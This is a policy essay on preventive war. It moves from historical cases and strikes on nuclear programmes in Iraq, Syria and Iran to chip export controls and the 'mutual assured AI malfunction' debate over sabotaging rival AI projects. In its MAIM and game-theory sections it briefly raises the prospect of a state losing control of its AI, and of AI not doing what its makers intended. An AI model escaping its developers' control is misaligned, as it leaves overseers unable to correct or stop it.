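The record of preventive war suffers from a selection problem, much as the lesson of Munich does. Power shifts that pass without war leave little to explain. Britain did not fight to stop the rise of the United States, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. A rising state that limits its growth for fear of attack also leaves no war to count, even though the threat of preventive war changed its behaviour. Evidence of motive in the wars that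 did happen may also be skewed, because a defeated leader such as Bethmann Hollweg has reason to describe an aggressive war as defensive.

Lemke's method deals with part of this, since it compares wars with the absence of war. Levy objects to how studies of this kind measure power, usually with one overall index built from figures such as population, steel output and military spending. The railways that frightened Germany and the Czech arms deal would barely affect that index. Lemke's result is therefore good evidence that a rival's gradual growth does not usually lead to war, but much weaker evidence about sudden jumps in strength, which are the shifts that are dangerous under Powell's condition and that people fear from AI.

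### Why leaders discounted the reaction

German and Japanese leaders did consider how other states would respond. The Kaiser called the December 1912 meeting after a warning that Britain would not stand aside if Germany attacked France. The younger Moltke expected to beat France before Britain's small army could matter. German leaders reasoned the same way about the United States in January 1917, when the navy promised that unrestricted submarine warfare would defeat Britain within months, before American troops could arrive in strength. In each case they planned for a short war, and when it turned out to be long, the states they had dismissed had time to mobilise.

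Decline was also easier to measure than the reaction to an attack. Japanese planners could count barrels of oil and tons of warships, but they had no such figures for how Americans would respond to Pearl Harbor, so they relied on the hope that the United States would settle. Tojo made this hope seem reasonable by citing Japan's 1904 war with Russia, although Russia had been fighting far from its capital with a revolution at home.

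Much depended on who was giving the advice. Generals asked whether a war can be won tend to answer about the battlefield, and Silverstone argues that this leaves out what kind of peace victory would produce. Bismarck asked about the peace and had the authority to overrule Moltke and Waldersee. In 1914 Bethmann Hollweg relied on the general staff's judgement of when Germany could still win. In Japan the army and navy ministers were serving officers, and either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister.

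Leaders who think war is inevitable worry little about making new enemies. Losing 5 units in a war now to avoid losing 10 in a later one makes sense only if the later war is more likely than not. If attacking now would bring in new enemies and raise the loss to 8, the later war has to be more than 80 per cent likely. A leader who is certain of the later war will attack in either case, and so has no reason to study the new enemies closely. Levy adds that people seem to discount future gains more heavily than future losses, so they give more weight to the prospect of decline than to anything they might gain through patience.

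Aschenbrenner's plan is to get so far ahead in AI that China accepts a deal. This is a race, not an attack, but it relies on a guess much like Japan's in 1941, that the Americans would settle once they saw how much they would lose by fighting on.

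## What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war against whole countries. A government that fears only one of its rival's technologies can attempt something smaller, such as bombing a single essential reactor or factory and then stopping. Plans to halt a rival's AI project by sabotage rely on much the same idea. Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, because states have attacked them often enough to leave a record.

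### Osirak, 1981

Supporters of such strikes usually cite Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor first. Eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. No Israelis died. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid had delayed Iraq's bomb by up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier.

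Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid gained much time. Iraq had asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused and sold it a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. The CIA estimated that this reactor could make about 1 kilogram a year, Iraqi scientists 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so making enough for one would have taken Iraq five years by the CIA's estimate and under eight months by Israel's.

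Iraq would also have had to hide the work from the French technicians who were at the reactor every day. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and use extra fuel, which France supplied. Reiter concludes that France would have noticed and cut off the fuel.

This argument is persuasive but not conclusive. International inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret nuclear work later in the 1980s, and France's right to keep technicians at the reactor ran only until 1989, so Iraq might have waited for that right to expire. But hiding a new building is easier than cheating in front of the people who help run the reactor, and Iraq would still have depended on French fuel.

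The raid also changed Iraq's nuclear programme. In September 1981 Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons, so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone, while it worked on enriching uranium at sites they did not know about. The raid probably does not explain all of this growth, because Iraq was also at war with Iran until 1988, which would have given Saddam a reason to want a bomb anyway.

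Jeremy Tamsett offers the best defence of the raid, arguing that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved slow and difficult. In August 1990 Iraq had one working enrichment centrifuge, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb in 1993 or 1994. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists had still not worked out how to design the weapon by 1991, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb by the Gulf War even without the raid.

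In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses newer Iraqi sources and partly agrees with each side. She finds that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a harder technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was still on the threshold of a bomb. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, she describes Iraq's political interest in a weapon before the raid as "inconsistent at best". Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build one. But Reiter's source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom several colleagues and inspectors accused of exaggerating or worse, so Braut-Hegghammer's account of inconsistent interest seems more likely.

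The 1991 war and the inspections that followed finally stopped Iraq's nuclear programme. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* treats Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor as an example of what Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a successful operation leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, Israel might have faced the Iraqi bomb it thought the raid had prevented.

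### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. The reactor had not started operating. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and did not retaliate or rebuild. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that few leaders condemned the attack.

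Iraq and Syria each had their main nuclear facility in one place, but Syria had far fewer resources to rebuild with. It had relied on North Korea for the reactor and lacked Iraq's oil money and pool of nuclear scientists. 19FortyFive's *History Unlearned?* counts the Syrian strike among the most effective because it came so early in the programme.

Israel also handled the two raids differently. In 1981 Menachem Begin publicly defended the attack within days and promised to stop any enemy from getting weapons of mass destruction. Israel did not officially admit the 2007 strike until 2018. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so its president, Bashar al-Assad, never had to explain to Syrians why he was not retaliating.

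Assad fell in 2024 without a nuclear weapon. The strike was only part of the reason, because the civil war that broke out in 2011 would have wrecked any new project. Syria could have tried again in the about four years between the strike and the war, but it did not.

### Sixteen attacks and many abandoned plans

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks delayed programmes less, because the attackers missed or did not know where the important plants were. A year later, Kreps and Fuhrmann counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, on Osirak in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria. The peacetime finding therefore rests on two cases, and Reiter disputes one of them.

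Most of the attacks came in wartime. The Allies attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which Germany needed for its reactor research. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in 1943, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. The German project they were trying to stop had already stalled. Iran bombed Osirak in September 1980, nine months before Israel did, and caused little damage. In 1991 American aircraft heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants but missed others that American intelligence had not found. Inspectors later found and dismantled much of what the bombers had missed.

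Governments have also planned strikes and then dropped them. Fuhrmann's list includes Egypt, which planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and India, which considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant several times in the 1980s and called off one raid at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant in the 1970s. John F. Kennedy considered bombing or sabotaging China's programme in the early 1960s, and Bill Clinton's administration considered attacking North Korea's in 1994.

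Iraq and Syria, which were attacked, did not get the bomb, while China, Pakistan and North Korea, which were not, did. This comparison unfairly favours strikes, because governments tend to attack only when the target looks easy. Iraq and Syria each had one reactor and no nuclear-armed ally likely to fight for them. Not every programme that escaped attack ended badly, either. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

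*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known strike on a nuclear programme between 1941 and 2000, and every strike that a state seriously considered. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had already fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had opposed interests. The prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation made no clear difference.

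That last result seems at odds with Fuhrmann's own case histories. He says that the United States left China and North Korea alone partly because the likely consequences of an attack looked too severe, and he quotes an Indian fear that "the international community would condemn us". One possible explanation is that the statistical study groups attacks together with plans. Fear of the consequences may deter governments much more from carrying out an attack than from planning one.

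### Iran, June 2025

Iran was a far harder target than Iraq or Syria. It had several enrichment plants, and the best protected, Fordow, was inside a mountain. A 2015 agreement had limited the programme, but Trump withdrew from it in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped observing its limits. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a bomb, although *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that it had been quietly advancing its weapons research.

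Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, some of them simultaneously in their homes so that none could warn the others. Israel also bombed two universities and apparently tried to destroy an archive of weapons research. On the night of 21 June, American bombers dropped the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on Fordow and Natanz, and American missiles hit Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

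Estimates of how far the 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to years, though Trump said they had obliterated it. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, reports that early intelligence assessments and Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggested a setback of only months. The Pentagon's intelligence agency first put it at under six months, according to *Military force may have delayed Iran’s nuclear ambitions*. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years.

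Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The delay to a bomb depends on the fastest route a country has left. If rebuilding the wrecked plants would take three years but finishing a small hidden plant would take six months, the strikes would have set Iran's nuclear industry back by three years and its bomb by six months. Officials could then truthfully quote either figure.

Iran may well have had such a route. Before the war it held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Grossi said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. War on the Rocks reports that Iran had stored the uranium in tunnels at Isfahan whose structure survived the bombing. If Iran could still reach it, it would not need a plant as large as Natanz to enrich it to weapons grade, though it would still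 have to build a working warhead.

Even a two-year delay would be shorter than the minimum of three years that made war worthwhile in the example built on Fearon's model. But that example assumed that the rival was certain to rise, and nobody knows whether or when Iran would have built a bomb if Israel had not attacked.

### The war of 2026

The ceasefire lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American forces alone hit more than 13,000 targets, according to *Was the Iran War Worth It?* (Froman 2026). Froman quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who listed the military objectives as Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its arms industry. The nuclear programme was a major reason for the war, but Trump had wider aims and urged Iranians to take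 over their government, so a second war so soon does not prove that Iran's nuclear plants had recovered.

In June 2025 Iran had fired missiles at Israel, and few got through. This time it also attacked the Arab Gulf states and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Froman stresses that this took few missiles and drones. Inflation rose and growth slowed around the world as a result, with the worst effects in the countries least able to cope.

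Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that fighting paused on 8 April and that the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June. The memorandum gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and on lifting sanctions, but the 17 August deadline passed without a deal.

Within days of the memorandum, Tehran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites (AFP, *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026). Grossi said the next day that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but they did not. The United States is now blockading Iran's ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes as of 7 December, though less intensely than in the spring (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

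By November 2026 the IAEA had gone almost a year and a half without checking Iran's enriched uranium, which the agency's guidelines say it should verify every month. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that since June 2025 inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which the bombing had not damaged. Iran told the agency it would not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites.

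The IAEA also says it does not know the exact location of a new Iranian enrichment plant or whether there is nuclear material inside, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the day the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning.

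In early December Qatar was trying to broker a deal. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) describes its draft, under which the United States would lift the blockade and release some frozen assets, Iran would let inspectors into the bombed sites, and nuclear talks would come later. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Iran had no IAEA inspectors in the country and that its leader had not authorised talks. *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, also reports him saying that Iranian expertise would be enough to rebuild the damaged sites.

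### Whether the strikes on Iran bought safety

Defenders of the strikes can cite one solid fact, which is that all three of the enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating in June 2025 are destroyed or badly damaged (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran had not tested a bomb by early December 2026, about eighteen months later. In Cook, Hoffman and Ewers's *The Iran War at Six Months* (2026), Ed Husain argues that a nuclear-armed Iran in control of the strait would have been far worse for the Gulf states than what they have been through, and that they are safer "for now".

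Defenders also think that Iran will find it hard to start again. Friedman, in *Special Roundtable on Iran*, summarises their reasoning that Iran could hardly rebuild its centrifuges in secret, because Israeli intelligence has penetrated the country so deeply, and that trying would bring more strikes. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* predicts that Iran will fail to restart its programme "like Iraq and Syria before it". Syria did not restart its programme, but Iraq did, on a larger scale.

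The case for the strikes therefore depends heavily on being able to see what Iran is doing and to bomb it again. Berenji (2025) points out in *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* that without inspectors, Israel will find it harder to tell when another strike is needed. In autumn 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, some of which inspectors would once have collected routinely. Spies can do part of the inspectors' work. They evidently knew where Iran's scientists slept, but the enriched uranium remains unaccounted for.

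Iran now has a reason to treat inspectors as a danger. It has told the IAEA that information about its programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", which suggests it fears that inspection reports could help someone choose targets. Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reports that Eslami rules out inspections as long as the agency refuses to condemn the strikes. His position would suit a government with something to hide, but it may also be sincere.

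Critics add that the attacks have made Iran want a bomb more, and Steven Cook argues in the same collection as Husain that its incentive is now greater than ever. A contributor to the Stimson Center's *Experts React* notes that Washington talks little of overthrowing the government of North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. Iran could also conclude that its nuclear programme makes it less safe. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* shows that Iranian leaders had come to believe before the war that their programme might invite an attack, and that they grew less secure as it advanced between 2023 and 2025. Froman suggests that they may now feel they can deter attacks by threatening to close the strait, though he doubts that this would deter Israel.

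Lawfare reports the worry that strikes on a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty will also make other states doubt that the treaty protects them. Critics weaken this argument when they describe Iran as complying with the treaty, since the IAEA's board had just found that it was not. But the board had not authorised an attack, and a country considering opening its sites to inspectors will notice that Israel attacked on the day of a planned inspection.

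Defenders are right about the strikes' effect on Iran's capacity, and critics are right about the effect on knowledge of the programme. The time the strikes gained is still unknown, because it depends on whether Iran can reach its uranium and whether its new leaders decide to use it.

### What success depended on

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps listed the conditions for a successful strike long before the attacks on Iran. They noted that Iraq and Syria each had a single main site, which Israel had located and which neither country could replace without foreign help. Iran had many sites, quite possibly some hidden ones, and enough trained people to rebuild by itself. The table applies these conditions to four cases and adds the target's ability to retaliate.

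| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iraq, 1991 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sites | one | one | many | several, one inside a mountain |
| Attacker knew the locations | yes | yes | only some | not the new Isfahan plant |
| Target could rebuild alone | not the reactor, but it had scientists to try another route | no | partly, until inspectors came | yes, according to Iran |
| Ability to retaliate | little, during its war with Iran | some, which it did not use | missiles fired at Israel | missiles, drones and the Strait of Hormuz |
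| Delay to a bomb | disputed, perhaps none | no bomb by the fall of Assad | inspectors ended the programme | months to two years, by estimates from 2025 |

Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war. In 2024 the two countries began firing missiles at each other, and the attack came a year later. Fuhrmann and Kreps were more accurate about the results. American and Israeli aircraft wrecked more of the known plants than a reader of their 2012 article might have expected, but Iran still had options because the attackers could not find everything.

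Destroying a country's only known important site did not guarantee success. Israel destroyed the main reactor in Iraq as thoroughly as the one in Syria, and met almost no retaliation either time. The results differed because Iraq had the people, the money and the will to try another route. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) puts forward the hypothesis that a strike may persuade a state in the early stages to give up, has mixed effects on one that is further along, and may drive the most advanced to finish a bomb. Syria fits the first part, but Iraq fits it poorly, because it was also some way from a bomb in 1981 and responded by trying harder.

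The effect of a strike also depends on what the attacker does afterwards. Braut-Hegghammer warns that strikes can give outsiders a false sense of security while the programme continues in secret, and advises addressing the fears that made the target want a bomb. Inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the Gulf War because Iraq had lost and had accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Israel had no such leverage over Iraq in 1981, and the United States and Israel have not gained it over Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* concludes that an air war alone cannot eliminate a programme as large as Iran's.

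Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the attacks that delayed a bomb came well before any threat was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law and the evidence tends to be weakest. In 2007 Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked George W. Bush to bomb a building at al-Kibar in Syria. American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. Israel bombed the building on the same evidence, and the backlash Bush feared did not come.

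## Whether a rival's AI programme could be stopped

Syria's reactor was a single building in the desert, whereas an AI programme consists of chips, electricity, software and several thousand skilled people. A government that wants to slow a rival down can target any of these, for example by refusing to sell the rival chips, secretly damaging its computer systems or bombing its data centres.

### Export controls on chips

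In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them. AI developers need these chips to train models, test new ideas and run many copies of a finished system, so a country short of them should fall behind in all three. Chips are also easier to withhold than ideas, because only a few companies can make them and they have to be physically shipped, whereas an engineer who changes jobs can take an algorithm along.

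Washington has changed its limits on chip exports to China so often that their effects are hard to measure. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips, made weaker versions for Chinese customers. The US government banned those in October 2023, so Nvidia designed another, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere. The same day, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the proceeds.

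The chip controls do seem to hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The large American lead in computing power is consistent with that, although the United States would probably have led anyway. Yet DeepSeek trained R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1, on one of the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. The average gap of seven months between Chinese and American models is hard to interpret too, because nobody can observe whether Chinese companies would have caught up without the controls or been just as far behind.

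Smugglers get some restricted chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries, which the original rules did not forbid.

China is also replacing what it cannot buy. Huawei designs its own AI chips, but its Chinese manufacturer has to make them with older machines than the Taiwanese company TSMC uses. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese firm, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei processor, so some of China's apparently home-grown supply had come from Taiwan. The controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which helps build the industry that would make the controls useless. They probably delay China now but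 will leave the United States with less leverage later.

Chip controls do not impose a deadline on China as the 1941 oil embargo did on Japan, and China, unlike Japan, can retaliate with export restrictions of its own. In October 2025 it announced much tighter limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars and missiles. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed that each country would suspend some of its newest restrictions, a kind of deal that the United States and Japan did not reach in 1941.

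But the comparison with 1941 becomes more worrying the better the export controls work. If China can buy Taiwan's best chips, a war that stopped the factories would cut off its supply. If the controls already deny it those chips, it has less to lose from such a war, and may even gain by cutting off the Americans too.

### The case for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to go beyond trade restrictions. Their 2025 strategy, as Michael Mazarr summarises it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, aims to stop dangerous AI from spreading, keep rivals from reaching superintelligence first, and deter any state from trying to get it alone. They call this deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They compare a country facing a rival's superintelligence with the Aztecs facing the conquistadors, and they also fear that a rival could lose control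 of its AI. In either case, they argue, the threatened state would disable the project rather than wait, by cyberattack if that was enough and by bombing data centres if it was not. They expect this threat to deter every state from racing for sole control.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, reduces the argument to three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). For simplicity, the United States is the leader and China the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

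1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power.

2. If China expects this, it will attack the American programme and delay it by at least six months.

3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

The second claim rests on Fearon's commitment problem. The United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests, and if it became dominant, nothing could hold it to a promise to leave China alone. To support the third claim, Delaney argues that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably agree to limit its own AI as well.

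Delaney puts the chances of the three claims at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the ones before it are true, which makes about 25 per cent for the whole argument. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. So for every three cases in which sabotage leads to a slowdown, two lead to a confrontation or an even more determined race. Not all of these two would end in war, because the Americans might just move their work to better-protected sites. Delaney also points out that the figures are linked, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

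Hendrycks and his co-authors also think the threat of sabotage is desirable, because it would make the two countries develop AI slowly and together. Delaney thinks whether it is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse it would be for the United States and China to share the future than for the United States to control it. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause could accept a good deal of danger to get one.

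### Knowing when to attack

Rehman and colleagues were among the first to object to MAIM. In April 2025 Peter Wildeford and Delaney published the post *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what would have to change before MAIM met the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics, and Delaney's later essay presents the objections alongside the answers.

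In the Cold War, each side could wait, because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on what it thinks its rival is about to achieve. Mazarr considers this the reverse of the logic that kept the nuclear peace, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

Delaney is more optimistic about detection. American companies probably cannot keep Chinese spies out, and an intelligence explosion that took months or years would give China time to notice. But spies can only report what a laboratory has built. China's government would still have to predict how the technology would change the balance of power, and influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence.

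No obvious line separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. The best candidate is the point at which AI systems speed up AI research, but that happens by degrees. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic varies greatly with the method of analysis, so a Chinese official could read it as proof that the line has already been crossed, or as insignificant. An American company could also enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

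The defenders answer that vague threats can deter too. No NATO country has said exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before being shot down, yet Russia would probably send more drones if it were sure they would be left alone. China could also show its limits by starting with small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. This is a fair reply, but a Russian pilot can stay safe by keeping well away from the border, and an AI company has no similar option because its business is to make progress.

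Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. If he is right, no single step would give a country dominance, and a rival would never reach a point where it had to strike. Powell's condition supports him, since under it a shift in power spread over many years never justifies a war. Mazarr adds that leaders act on their perceptions, so a government that expected a sudden leap might attack even if none was coming.

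A sudden leap in AI capability would create a different problem for MAIM, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. Each side would therefore have a reason to finish quickly and in secret. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that a prize this large destroys deterrence, because both sides would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first.

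### What an attack would achieve

Cyberattacks are the mildest and most likely form of sabotage. States already use them against each other without going to war. But Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that known attacks have mostly had tactical effects rather than the strategic ones some had hoped for, though AI may change this. In the best-known case, Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

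Physical attacks would do more damage, but there are many targets. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, and that protecting it would take time and money, during which China might catch up. Mazarr and Delaney are partly discussing different aims. A handful of very large clusters may be enough to train the best models, so an attacker might interrupt one training run by hitting a few sites, but stopping the whole programme would mean hitting nearly every site repeatedly.

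Growth also limits how far an attack can set a programme back. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys nine-tenths of it but new chips keep arriving on schedule. A year later the country has 1.1 times its original stock instead of 2 times, which puts it about ten months behind. After three years it has 7.1 times its original stock instead of 8, and is only two months behind. The government could also pool the surviving chips. If the leading company had been using a quarter of the country's chips before an attack destroyed half of the total, giving it all the remaining ones would double its computing power.

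An attacker could get a longer delay by destroying the chip factories as well. But most of the factories that make the best American chips are in Taiwan, so China would have to attack Taiwan and start the war that it and the United States fear most. Even then, American researchers would know what they had learned about algorithms.

Ten months is far less than the three years that made war worthwhile in the example built on Fearon's model. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of months could be decisive might still think ten months worth having. But the attacker would have to use them to overtake a rival that was now devoting every chip it had to the race, or to reach an agreement with a country it had just bombed.

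### Retaliation and blame

Fear of retaliation is the most obvious reason for China not to attack. Two nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major war directly. Data centres now serve the economy and the armed forces as well as AI laboratories, so Americans might see an attack on them as an attack on the country. Americans might also think a Chinese threat to attack was a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Delaney suggests that small acts of sabotage would make the threat believable. But they would also give American hawks time to argue against giving in.

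China might see no need to attack if it believed it could catch up by stealing a finished model or copying the leader's methods within months. Delaney counters that a shortage of chips may prevent China from competing even if it has the same models as the United States. The more successful American export controls are at making the lead permanent, the stronger China's reason to destroy that lead by force.

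A saboteur that stays hidden avoids retaliation but deters nobody. A company whose training run collapsed might blame its own engineers. If it did suspect an attack, it could blame the wrong country. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia cannot hope to compete. For MAIM to work, the attacker has to let the victim know who did it and why, and so risk retaliation. Rendall and colleagues also warn that secret attacks could lead to war. A country might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems, and each side could then fight expecting to win.

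Better defences would help, but as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*, if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. For this reason, Delaney says supporters of MAIM should want remote data centres, where an attack would kill fewer people, but not the strongest possible cybersecurity. That advice conflicts with the need to prevent theft. By contrast, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) prioritises making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, whoever is ahead. Hardening sites would probably make attacks rarer but more violent.

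The two countries might cooperate more easily if both feared the technology itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games, then adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and AI that does not do what its makers intended. These dangers could create the conditions for cooperation to limit that spread.

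### Whether nuclear powers would go to war over AI

The RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash treat the question as a problem of preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four variables: the expected shift in power (including its size and speed), how well an attack would work, how much it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger, which is what Fearon's leader fears.

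Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of preventive war is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect these changes to come fast and the first country to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as most technologies have, a country that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to fight. The practical advice is to spread data centres out, protect them and build spares, so that an attack looks expensive and futile.

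Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, infers from Burdette and Demelash's work that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become, though normally good, also gives them the beliefs that make a preventive attack more likely. Lower expectations would reduce that risk but be worse for everything else, including getting governments to take precautions.

Their finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one may reflect the evidence each government has. A government trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, while one that already has AGI has seen what it can do. The government with AGI is also the stronger side by then, and Levy found that weak states rarely start preventive wars.

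Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a strategy game in which teams represent governments and AI companies. Players whose governments are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI, and the game's developers say concern about this has grown over time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise with simulated officials. Participants who thought that AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response and were willing to bypass the government's usual procedures. No lives are at stake in these games, and their designers assume that the technology will be transformative, so the exercises are better evidence of what people do once they accept that premise than of how likely leaders are to accept it.

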